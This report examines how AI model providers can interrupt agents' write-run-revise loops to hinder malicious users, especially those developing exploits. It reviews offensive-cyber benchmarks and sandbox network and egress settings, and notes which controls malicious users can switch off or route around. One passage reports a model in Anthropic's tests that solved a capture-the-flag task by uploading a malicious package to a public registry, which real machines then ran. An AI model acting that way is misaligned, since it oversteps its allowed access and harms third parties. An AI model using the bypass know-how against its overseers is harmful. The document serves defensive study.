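# Interrupting AI agents' execution loops to prevent misuse

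## How the execution loop works and where it can be interrupted

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, and chooses its next step based on the results. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and people who want malicious software can use them the same way. An agent that runs its own code sees the errors, corrects them and tries again, so it can turn a faulty malicious program into a working one without help from a skilled human. Many safeguards against misuse check one request or answer at a time, whereas loop-level controls act on the cycle of writing, running and revising code. These controls include limits on what the code can reach, limits on who gets which tools, systems that look for repeated debugging of malware, and ways to stop the work once such a system finds it.

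### A script that fails and gets fixed

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a spreadsheet and asks for last month's total sales. The agent writes a short script and runs it, but the script crashes because some of the amounts include a currency sign, so it tries to add a number to text. The agent reads the error message, which the shop owner never sees, then adds a line that strips the sign and runs the script again. This time it prints a total.

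The execution loop is this cycle of writing code, running it, reading the result and revising. Execution feedback is whatever a run returns, such as output, error messages or test results. A verifier is any check that shows the agent, or the person directing it, whether an attempt succeeded. The shop owner's agent had a poor verifier, since a script can run to the end and still print the wrong total. Automated tests are usually better. In an example from *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one of them, then runs the tests again and gets three passes. The job takes three rounds of tool use and a closing message.

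Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. That software, the scaffold, also gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. Anthropic and OpenAI both call it a harness. The scaffold can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a faulty or hostile program away from everything else on the machine.

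*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the model requests a command, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request, which could take hundreds of tool calls. Each query includes the conversation so far, along with any errors. Once the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The provider therefore receives a series of requests, most longer than the last, and at each one it can check what the agent is doing and decline to answer.

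### The attacker

The attacker in this setting is a user who deliberately directs the agent to do harm, and the agent follows those instructions. Agents that act against their own users and agents that third parties have tricked are separate problems.

Much of the advice on securing agents is meant for cases where an attacker tricks the agent, and some of it doesn't apply when the user is malicious. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names indirect prompt injection as the primary threat. In this attack, an adversary plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a code repository, and the user is the victim. Having the user approve risky actions makes sense against this threat, although NVIDIA warns that people fall into approving them unread. Approval does nothing to stop a malicious user, who will simply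 approve the harmful actions.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex: a sandbox that limits what commands can technically do, and a policy on when the agent must stop and ask. Approval requests go to the user by default, and the user can switch both layers off. This is a reasonable way to protect a programmer's own laptop, but it does not stop a programmer with bad intentions. NVIDIA's mandatory controls include limits on outgoing network traffic, which could also hinder a malicious user if someone else controls them.

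### What a filter on single outputs can miss

If the program in the shop owner's loop were malicious, the first version might fail because a library is missing, the next because a value has the wrong type, and a later one because a file is in the wrong place. Each correction is a few lines that any programmer might write, so a filter that checks only those lines would have no reason to block them. Together, though, the corrections turn a broken harmful program into a working one. The feedback reveals no more about the program's purpose than the corrections do. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a service that runs Claude's code, returns each command's output, any error text and a return code, where zero means success regardless of what the command was for.

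This argument is based on how the loop is built rather than on measurements, and it has limits. A malicious program may be recognizable from its first draft or the user's opening request, so a filter on single outputs can catch it before there is anything to debug. A filter can also read more than the latest answer. Each Codex request includes the conversation so far, which gives the provider most of the material for a wider judgement at every step. Checking only the last few lines is a design choice, presumably made for cost and speed. The history can be incomplete, though, because Codex shortens it when it grows too long and one project may stretch over several conversations.

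Even reading the whole session would not settle every case. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability research and malware analysis among the defensive work whose techniques can also do real harm. A defender who debugs a demonstration exploit leaves much the same record as a criminal who debugs a real one. Seeing more of the session therefore gives a provider better evidence about what the program does, but often little about what the user wants it for.

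### Five points at which a provider can act

A provider can interrupt the loop when the model produces output, when code runs, when the agent uses the network, when results are returned, and when the agent needs permission to continue. These points differ in what the provider must know before it acts and in who controls them.

The model's output is the broadest of these interruption points, because the model can act only by requesting actions in its output. The provider can train the model to refuse, and it can add a classifier, a separate automated system that labels requests, outputs or whole sessions as allowed or suspicious. OpenAI did both for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used classifiers to send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 as a fallback model, a less capable model that answers when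 a request is flagged. Both methods require the provider to recognise harm in the text, which is difficult when the text looks like a run of ordinary corrections.

Controlling how code runs depends less on recognizing misuse. Whoever operates the sandbox decides what a program can do in it and for how long, whether or not anyone suspects the program. Anthropic's container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space, a cap on execution time, and only the libraries that Anthropic preinstalled. These limits probably have more to do with cost and general security than with misuse, but a program that needs more resources or other libraries won't run properly there. NVIDIA points out that software that checks an agent's commands before they run can't track what happens once a command starts another program. Inspecting each requested command therefore doesn't give a provider full control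 over what executes. Limits in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

At the network, the usual control is an egress restriction, a limit on which outside addresses and services the code in a sandbox can reach. Products differ a good deal here even where the provider owns the sandbox:

- Anthropic's code execution container has no internet access at all.
- Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's machines, has a setup phase that can use the network to install software. The agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access.
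- The hosted sandboxes that OpenAI offers to developers allow outbound traffic by default. A developer can block it, or restrict it to a list of between 1 and 100 named hosts.

A provider may fully control a network and still leave it open, so in judging a safeguard, the default setting matters at least as much as who owns the machine.

An agent can't use the error from a failed run unless something passes it back. A provider that runs the code could in principle withhold the error text, or report only that the run failed, but then honest users' agents would also have to guess what went wrong. If the code runs on the user's machine, the provider has much less control. The provider receives the result in the next request and can decline to show it to the model, but the user already has it. The provider also has to trust that the result is accurate. Anthropic explains that for tools that run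 on the customer's side, Claude receives only the tool's description and whatever result the customer's software sends back.

Permission to continue covers everything that decides whether there is a next round: ending a session, suspending an account, or letting the work go on under conditions. Some limits in existing products only resemble controls of this kind. Anthropic caps the number of rounds in the loop that runs on its own servers, but at the cap the loop only pauses, and the developer can resend the conversation to continue. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets the developer cap rounds or spending. A cap of two rounds would have stopped the test-fixing example before the edit, but neither is capped by default, and a malicious developer would have no reason to set a limit.

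Blocking a single action may redirect an agent's work without ending it. Anthropic notes that when the scaffold denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A control meant to end the work therefore has to stop the loop.

A stop can be temporary. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI started by checking whole accounts and planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Users who lost access to the model could regain it by joining a verified access programme, which gives wider permissions to people who have proved their identity and purpose.

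### Three arrangements

How many of these points a provider holds depends on whose machines do the work.

In arrangement (a), the model and the code both run on the provider's servers. OpenAI says that in its API, the model proposes commands and the platform runs them in an isolated environment. Anthropic's code execution tool works the same way. Its servers run each command and return the result to the model, normally within a single request, so the customer's software takes no part in the loop. The provider also has a record of the activity; Anthropic, for example, keeps container data, including files and outputs, for up to 30 days.

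In arrangement (b), the provider hosts the model on its servers, where the provider can see and stop requests, and the code runs on the user's machine. Command-line coding agents usually work this way. The model sends a request to the user's computer, the scaffold there runs the command, and the result goes back to the model. This arrangement is common. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves, though many of these are business functions that don't involve running new code.

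The vendors ship these agents with safeguards that protect users but don't constrain them. By default, the command-line version of Codex blocks network access and lets the agent write only in the active project folder, and the operating system enforces both rules. OpenAI also documents how to loosen or remove these limits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes permission modes for its own coding agent that range from asking before every edit and command to an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. The user picks the mode.

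In arrangement (c), the user runs everything. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware. The user also supplies the scaffold and, if they want one, a sandbox. No provider sees the requests. A user can keep the same scaffold when moving from (b) to (c). For example, OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line agent, and Bolin notes that users can configure which server it sends requests to, so it works with any server that implements the same interface.

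The provider's hold on the five points is correspondingly uneven:

| Arrangement | Model's output | Running of code | Network | Return of results | Permission to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Model and code on the provider's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some products leave it open by default | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Hosted model, code on the user's machine | Yes | No; the provider sets defaults that the user can change | No; the provider sets defaults that the user can change | Partly: the provider can keep a result from the model, but not from the user | Yes for the model's further help, and for the loop itself if the provider also runs the scaffold; no for code the user already has |
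| (c) User runs everything | No, apart from training before release | No | No | No | No |

The qualification about the scaffold in (b) is needed because newer products split the work differently. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta in September of an API with which OpenAI runs the scaffold as well as the model. The code can run in an OpenAI sandbox or in an environment that the customer provides, which may be a remote sandbox or a laptop, according to OpenAI's *Architecture*. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a similar choice between a cloud sandbox and the customer's own infrastructure, with the event history stored on Anthropic's side. If the customer supplies the machine, the provider still controls neither the code nor the network. But the provider runs the loop, issues the commands, and can stop without waiting for the customer's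 software to ask for another round. It is therefore in a stronger position to interrupt misuse than it would be with an ordinary command-line agent.

"The user" may also be two parties. A company that builds a product on a hosted model often runs the code on its own servers for its customers. If the attacker is one of those customers, the company can interrupt the loop at the sandbox, the network or the return of results, even though the model's provider can't. If the attacker is the company itself, or a lone developer with an account, the attacker controls those points, and the provider can intervene only at the model's output or by withholding permission to continue. To do either, the provider must recognise misuse from the requests it receives.

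A plain chat window without tools can replace the command-line agent in (b). A person acts as a human relay by running the model's code and pasting the errors back into the conversation, which is slower than having the scaffold do it automatically.

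## Estimating how much an attacker gains from the loop

The value of a loop-level control is the advantage it takes away from an attacker. Researchers can estimate that advantage by comparing how often the same model completes the same harmful task, on the same budget, with the loop intact and with the control in place. Most of the relevant research measures how success grows when an agent gets more rounds, attempts or computing time. A few studies instead remove code execution or its results. No study in either group tested a provider's controls against real attackers, so an estimate has to combine the two kinds of evidence.

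### Rounds and fresh attempts

The founding study is *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). They objected that most safety audits test an agent in its original form, whereas an attacker can spend computing time improving it. They assumed an attacker with a fixed budget and no help from experts or stronger models, so the agent can learn only from its own interactions with the target.

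Their agent works in two nested loops. The inner loop, which is the execution loop, runs until the agent solves the task or uses up N rounds. If the agent fails, the outer loop wipes its memory and starts a new attempt, up to k attempts in all. With N at 20 and k at 10, the agent gets up to 200 actions, but it cannot use what it learned in earlier attempts.

The outer loop helps only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked. Wei and colleagues argue that such verifiers are unusually common in cybersecurity, because a decrypted message is readable and an exploit either gives access or doesn't. Successful attacks also earn enough to fund many failed ones.

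The value of k also depends on whether the target can be reset. A resettable target, such as a program file on the attacker's own machine, returns to the same starting state after each attempt or exists in many identical copies. A non-resettable target keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call resettable targets "non-stateful" environments and non-resettable ones "stateful". Against a non-resettable target, k is 1, because the agent can take many steps but can't undo a bad one.

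The distinction between them depends partly on the defender, since a live system reacts to failed attempts only if the defender detects them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents against a staging environment with the same defences as its live systems. AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. An attacker may also be able to practise on a substitute system before attacking the real one, which makes part of the work resettable even when the final step isn't.

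### What Wei and colleagues measured

The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in a scaffold from New York University (NYU). Its tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which the contestant gets a description and some files and has to find a hidden string, the flag. There were three benchmarks:

- InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 that were unsolvable, used 54 for development and kept 36 for testing.
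- NYU CTF has 200 challenges from the university's annual competition.
- Cybench has 40 challenges from four competitions.

Raising the number of attempts (k) from 1 to 10 and the number of rounds per attempt (N) from 10 to 30 both increased success, but each addition helped less than the one before. Earlier research on repeated attempts found a similar curve, roughly exp(−c·k^−b) with c and b positive, which flattens as it approaches 1. With extra rounds, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and in long attempts the record of past actions began to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

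Wei and colleagues also let the attacker improve the agent itself. The model could rewrite its task instructions after each failure, train on its own successful runs, or redesign its workflow. Training on only 33 successful runs raised its score on tasks it had not seen.

The best-known result compares these strategies at a budget of 8 hours on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor, which cost less than $36. The unmodified agent, with 20 rounds, solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks on its first attempt. The best strategy, rewriting the instructions between attempts on resettable targets, gave a relative improvement of more than 40%, which implies a success rate of at least about 81%. Raising k or N alone gained less.

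This figure measures how much extra looping helps an agent that already loops, since the unmodified agent had 20 rounds. It doesn't measure what an attacker would lose without the loop. The test set is so small that a single task moves the score by nearly three points, and the tasks were meant for teenagers. The model dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones. The study's distinction between k and N and its argument about resettable targets are more lasting contributions than the 40% figure.

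### Newer models and larger budgets

Later studies mostly measure budgets in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less from the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

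Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a practice network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. The publication also estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human. For one recent model, that length grew from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million.

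Researchers at AISI and two universities looked for the point where this growth stops. Their paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, including a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that was already completing most of the steps. An earlier version of that model had kept improving up to the limit in AISI's first tests. AISI warned that its practice networks lack some security features and are easier targets than real ones.

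A limit on how long an agent can keep working therefore probably hinders long jobs the most and short ones little. What counts as a long job changes as models improve. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a limit can reduce their success more on the hardest work, but they also solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, which take humans up to 12 hours, even when AISI capped the models at 2.5 million tokens.

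Token budgets are an imperfect measure of the number of rounds, because a larger budget also allows longer reasoning between actions. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) separated the two and found that, for the same amount of computing, adding rounds raised success more than adding reasoning per round. This supports attributing much of the gain to interaction, although the study is more than a year old and did not test malware or exploits.

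Money is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 a run, a task that works 30% of the time costs about $33 per success. A control that halved the success rate would double that to $67, which would hardly deter anyone who expects to earn thousands. Cost per success is lowest at an intermediate number of rounds, because with too few almost nothing works, and with too many the agent uses most of its tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

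An attacker can respond by abandoning a long attempt and starting again. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. At the largest budgets, ten attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks used for the comparison. The advantage was only about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and 6 on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. On these two benchmarks, it appeared only when each short attempt had somewhere between half a million and three million tokens. Some of the newest models did better with one long attempt on certain benchmarks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that, late in a run, starting independent new sessions gained more than continuing.

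These comparisons count a success if any attempt works, so they assume a verifier that can identify a successful attempt. They also assume that the target can be reset. When both assumptions hold, an attacker whose long session ends early may lose fairly little by starting another.

### Taking execution or its results away

A more direct way to estimate the loop's value is to disable parts of it and measure the effect. In *Co-RedTeam*, He, Fox and colleagues (2026) built a group of cooperating agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities, then removed its components one at a time. Removing code execution hurt performance the most, by a wide margin. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary bug repair and found almost no effect.

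| Study | Task | With execution | Without execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cybench, capture the flag | 59.1% | 17.5% |
| He and colleagues | BountyBench, exploit tasks | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| He and colleagues | CyberGym, reproducing known vulnerabilities | 31.5% | 14.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Bug repair, Claude Code with test commands blocked | 67% | 63% |
| Lin and colleagues | Bug repair, Codex told not to run tests | 75% | 73% |

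The Cybench figure probably overstates the value of feedback. An agent often has to run something to obtain the flag, so He and colleagues didn't use this benchmark to test two tools that only read code. Some of the drop therefore comes from tasks that nobody could finish without running something. CyberGym is a fairer test because the agent has to produce a program that triggers a known vulnerability, and it could in principle write one without running it. The success rate on CyberGym fell by a little over half.

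He and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from 1 to 20 on Cybench. Success peaked at around 13 rounds with Gemini 3 Pro and at around 17 with the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose peak was lower.

Lin and colleagues gave three coding agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which the agent receives a real software project and a description of a bug. Forbidding the two commercial agents to run code lowered their success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. In most of these runs, the ban was only an instruction, backed up by leaving out the libraries the tests needed, and Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway. Blocking the commands outright increased Claude Code's drop to four points. With 100 tasks in each comparison, the study can't rule out a real loss of several points, but it does rule out a collapse like the one He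 and colleagues saw.

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the commercial agents finished between 54% and 66% of tasks in a single edit, so there was often nothing to iterate on. Second, between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs had passed the tests that the agent chose to run, so the agent usually had no sign that the repair had failed. More rounds don't help much when the verifier is poor, as it was for these repairs and for the shop owner's script, which can print the wrong total without crashing.

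The two kinds of task also differ in what the agent can learn by reading. An agent fixing a bug can learn most of what it needs from the bug report and the source code. According to He and colleagues, exploits often fail because of wrong assumptions or quirks of the environment, which only show up when the code runs. Neither study covered debugging malware, which probably falls in between, with some mistakes that a strong model would avoid or catch by rereading and others that depend on the machine where the program has to work.

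A provider that runs the code can take the milder step of letting the program run but withholding the results from the agent. *CheckerBench* (2026) comes close to testing this, on harmless work. Its agents write checkers, programs that scan source code for a particular type of bug, across 300 tasks. In one condition, the builds and analyses ran as usual, but the agent received only a neutral receipt. Pass rates fell substantially. The surviving checkers were also worse, with 16 of their 64 saved alerts false, against 2 of 78 with normal feedback. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) removed diagnostic feedback from a system that writes and improves small programs. Performance fell by 28% on a maze problem and 31% on a packing problem, to nearly the level of random selection. The system could still choose among candidates, so detailed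 feedback seems to help more than a bare score.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much models gain from learning only whether their answers are right. Six models could resubmit answers as often as they liked. In one condition they were told after each submission whether it was right, and in the other they got only an acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, resubmitting added 25.2 points with the verdict and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, agents could run code in both conditions, so they could check some of their work themselves. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro were 16.0 points with the verdict and 12.7 without it. On TerminalBench, the verdict made no statistically significant difference to final success, but with it agents reached 90% of their gain in 5 submissions instead of 14.

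Outside feedback on whether its work succeeded therefore matters most to a model that can't test that work itself. If the provider hides the error messages but the attacker can still see whether the program works, much of the loop still works.

### A program with five faults

In a hypothetical program with five independent faults, each attempt to fix a fault succeeds with probability 0.6. If the agent gets only one attempt at the whole program, the probability that it fixes all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

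Error messages let the agent keep the fixes that worked and retry only those that failed. After t tries, a given fault remains with probability 0.4^t, so the program works with probability (1 − 0.4^t)^5. This probability is 42% after two tries per fault and 88% after four.

Without error messages, the agent rewrites the whole program each time and gets only a pass or fail result, with no indication of which fixes worked. With a 7.8% chance of passing per rewrite, the chance that at least one of n rewrites passes is 1 − (1 − 0.078)^n, or about 80% for 20 rewrites.

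| Tries | With error messages | With a pass/fail check only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 42% | 15% |
| 4 | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The middle column assumes that each run reveals every remaining fault. If the program stops at the first fault, as the shop owner's script did, four tries per fault can take up to 16 runs.

Hiding error messages therefore achieves little if the attacker keeps a verifier and has unlimited attempts. About 26 blind rewrites succeed as often as four rounds with feedback, and a scaffold can produce them unattended. If something else, such as a cap on retries, limits the attacker to four tries, hiding the messages cuts success from 88% to 28%. Removing the verifier as well would do far more, because an attacker with 20 rewrites and no way to test them would have to pick one, and it would work 8% of the time.

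With ten faults instead of five, four tries with error messages still succeed 77% of the time, but 20 blind rewrites succeed only 11% of the time. Hiding errors should therefore hinder an attacker much more when writing a large program than a small one.

The gain also depends on the model. A better model gains less from the loop on easier tasks but can still gain a lot on harder ones. If each fix works with probability 0.9, the first version of the five-fault program works 59% of the time, which leaves less for the loop to add. With 20 faults, the same model would succeed 12% of the time at first and 82% after a second try at each. This fits what McFadyen and colleagues observed. On TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting because they solved more tasks at the first submission. On several benchmarks, the tasks that newer models were the first to solve tended to be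 harder.

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but in real debugging they often aren't, for several reasons. Most commonly, a model that doesn't know how to fix something tends to fail in the same way again, as Wei and colleagues' agent did when it kept repeating a command. On three of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended with budget remaining because the model was submitting essentially the same answer. If a fifth of all programs contain a fault the model can't fix, its success rate can't exceed 80%, however many times it tries. The 80% calculated for 20 blind rewrites is also generous, because the same model is likely to make the same mistakes in each version.

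Fixes can also interfere with one another. *AgentModernize* (2026) tested a system that rewrites old business software, with and without feedback from a validator. Feedback lifted three of the eight scenarios from zero to scores between 25% and 53%. It lowered the scores of two others, one of them from 75.8% to 12.1%, because the corrections broke parts that had worked. The average score was 23.8% without feedback and 23.0% with it. An agent can limit this damage by going back to its best version, but it needs a verifier to identify that version.

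If the target can't be reset, the tries aren't independent because each one changes the conditions for the next. A failed attempt may lock the account or alert the defender. The formulas then apply only to the attacker's practice beforehand, and the real attempt is closer to the one-shot case.

### Which harms depend most on the loop

AISI concludes that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. It does little where feedback is weak or absent, as on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Every model McFadyen and colleagues tested on it levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and someone without a verifier would not have known which answer to keep.

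By this measure, the harms that depend most on the loop are exploits for a particular piece of software, intrusions that take dozens of steps across a network, and large malicious programs that have to work on unfamiliar machines. Each can fail in many places and gives fairly clear signs of success. Finding vulnerabilities is harder to classify. He and colleagues say that an agent can often do it by reasoning about code alone, but their system's detection rate on BountyBench fell from 12.5% to zero without execution. Because the starting rate was so low, the drop isn't strong evidence either way.

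Other harms need only one good answer from the model. A convincing scam message is useful as soon as it is written, and the attacker learns how well it works from victims' responses over days, without running any code. A short malicious script may work the first time if a strong model writes it, as many of the single-edit repairs did. Revealing dangerous technical knowledge is itself harmful. If acting on that knowledge requires physical work, feedback comes from a laboratory or workshop, too slowly for an agent to run dozens of rounds in an afternoon. In all these cases, the provider's main chance to intervene is before the model's output reaches the user.

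## Restricting what sandboxed code can reach

For harms that take many rounds, a provider that owns the sandbox can limit what the code can reach without deciding what the code is for. These limits require owning the machine, so they apply when the provider runs both the model and the code, or when a company runs the code for its own customers. Network restrictions matter most, and a few other settings keep code from getting around them.

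### Eight settings and what they cost

Suppose two customers use the same hosted sandbox. One is a developer whose agent is building a booking website and needs a few dozen software packages and a connection to a payment company's test server. The other is an attacker who wants an exploit for a widely used web server program to use against companies that run it.

The provider begins by blocking all outgoing connections. The attacker's code can no longer contact a real company's server from the provider's machines, and nobody outside can send it commands. But the developer's agent can't install packages or reach the payment server either, so a complete block suits only jobs that need no outside connection, like the shop owner's spreadsheet.

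How the provider enforces the block matters because an attacker can write code that ignores any rule that isn't enforced. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scoring system that grades each of a sandbox's protections from 0 to 4. At grade 1, a program can ignore the rule. At grade 2, software enforces it, but an operator could change the configuration. At grade 3, the core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it applies. At grade 4, the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox; for example, the sandbox may have no network device. Grade 1 may restrain an honest customer's agent, but it won't stop a malicious customer.

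Most customers need exceptions, so the provider next lists the destinations that code may contact. In *Running Codex Safely*, Vaughan (2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own use of Codex. The network allows expected destinations, requires approval for unknown ones, and silently refuses those on a blocklist. NVIDIA recommends blocklists that local users can't override, and a new approval for each exception rather than a lasting one. To prevent misuse, the provider has to give the approval, because an attacker using the agent would approve everything. A developer whose code needs to contact a payment company's server then has to wait for the provider to add it to the list.

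A list of permitted hosts is also a coarse control, because many useful sites accept uploads as well as serve downloads. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a case from Anthropic's tests in which a model got the answer to a capture-the-flag task by uploading a malicious package to a public registry. Real machines later downloaded the package and ran it. A safer rule would also limit what code may do at each host, for instance by allowing downloads but not uploads. Developers would then have to publish packages from outside the sandbox.

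All permitted traffic should pass through a proxy, a server between the sandbox and the internet that checks each request against the list and records it. The records don't block anything themselves, but they give a detection system evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. However, some tools fail behind a proxy, and the proxy can inspect encrypted traffic only by decrypting it, which exposes customers' data to the provider. The records can also be used to measure the burden on honest users. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the settings need tuning.

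Before a program can contact a site by name, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup sends a message out, so it can leak data even from a sandbox that blocks all other network traffic. NVIDIA therefore recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted lookup servers. Developers will rarely notice this restriction unless their project uses private names that those servers can't resolve. The setting adds little protection on its own and mainly closes a gap in the general block.

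Packages come from a mirror, an internal copy of the public registries from which programmers install software. A mirror removes the need to contact those registries directly, and the provider can leave out packages it knows to be malicious. The drawback for the developer is that a package may be missing or out of date. Anthropic's container needs no mirror because it offers only preinstalled libraries, which is stricter and would probably rule out the booking website. The setup phase in Codex cloud serves the same purpose as a mirror, although code that runs during that phase still has network access.

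A mirror does little to hinder the attacker and may even help. If the target is open-source software, the mirror may supply copies of it, including old versions with known flaws. Removing old versions would break legitimate projects that depend on them, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who already has a copy to upload.

The provider should also keep credentials, such as passwords and access keys, out of the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets instead of sharing them with the agent. In one common design, a component outside the sandbox adds the key to each request as it leaves, so the code never holds it. This takes extra configuration for each service, and tools that expect a key in a file may not work. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox limits what a hostile program can steal from the provider or an honest customer. It doesn't stop an attacker from entering credentials stolen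 elsewhere, though the code can't use them on outside systems while the network stays closed.

Caps on run time and computing power prevent other kinds of abuse, such as guessing passwords for days or leaving a program running to control infected machines. They also interrupt developers' work when a large build or a long test suite hits the limit. Debugging runs usually take seconds, so a cap on each run hardly affects the attacker's loop. A cap on the whole session would affect long jobs more, but the attacker can start another session and lose fairly little if the target can be reset.

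Finally, the provider erases the sandbox between sessions. This removes any malicious program that would otherwise remain for the next session, and it keeps one customer's files separate from another's. However, the developer's agent has to reinstall its packages and may lose unfinished work, and an attacker who saved the exploit can upload it again. Erasure can also destroy evidence of misuse, so a provider that wants to review flagged sessions has to copy the records elsewhere first.

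### Why this hinders deployment more than debugging

With all eight settings in place, the attacker can still do much of the work inside the sandbox.

| Stage of the attacker's work | With the restrictions in place |
|---|---|
| Writing and compiling the exploit | Works as before |
| Debugging it against a local copy of the target | Works as before, once the copy is in the sandbox |
| Trying it on a real company's server | Blocked |
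| Installing malicious software on victims' machines and controlling it from the sandbox | Blocked |
| Taking the finished program away | Works as before, because output returns to the customer through the provider |

The effect of restricting outbound network access depends on whether the agent can check its work inside the sandbox. An agent can test an exploit for a common program on a local copy and see whether it works, so the execution loop runs exactly as it would with an open network. The agents that He and colleagues tested did much worse without code execution, but a network restriction still allows code execution, so an attacker developing such exploits would presumably lose little.

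An attacker breaking into a particular company's network, by contrast, usually has no copy of it, so only the real systems can show whether a step worked. Blocking the sandbox's network access then removes the verifier as well as the means of attack, and the agent can't iterate on the live part of the job. This is a real benefit because the loop helps a great deal with such intrusions, but the benefit is smaller if the attacker can build a realistic substitute to practise on.

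Even where the restriction works, it applies only to the provider's machines. An attacker can run the finished program elsewhere, or use a hosted model with an agent that runs on the attacker's own computer. Providers can require outbound controls from customers who apply for verified access, but the customers then have to operate them. A working restriction reliably keeps attackers from using the provider's sandboxes to launch attacks. They have to supply their own machines and connections instead, which is little trouble for a skilled criminal but may delay a beginner.

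### Defaults in current products

The main products from OpenAI and Anthropic differ both in their default network setting and in who can change it.

| Product | Network while the agent works, by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code execution container | Off | Anthropic |
| Codex cloud | Off, after a setup phase that can use the network | The user |
| OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for developers | On | The developer, who can block it or list up to 100 hosts |
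| Codex on the user's own machine | Off | The user |

If the customer is the attacker, only Anthropic's container imposes a limit, because the customer can open the network in the other three, or leave it open in OpenAI's hosted sandboxes. Codex's defaults are meant to protect honest users.

If the attacker is instead a customer of a company that built its product on one of these sandboxes, the attacker is subject to the company's settings. Many companies probably keep the default settings, so a closed default would protect more of them, but every developer whose product calls outside services would have to do extra configuration. OpenAI chose an open default for developers, which favours convenience. It could tighten this default without rebuilding anything, since the option to list permitted hosts already exists.

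### How well the restrictions held in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and AISI both ran tests in which agents attacked real systems outside the test. OpenAI had closed the network, while AISI had deliberately left it open.

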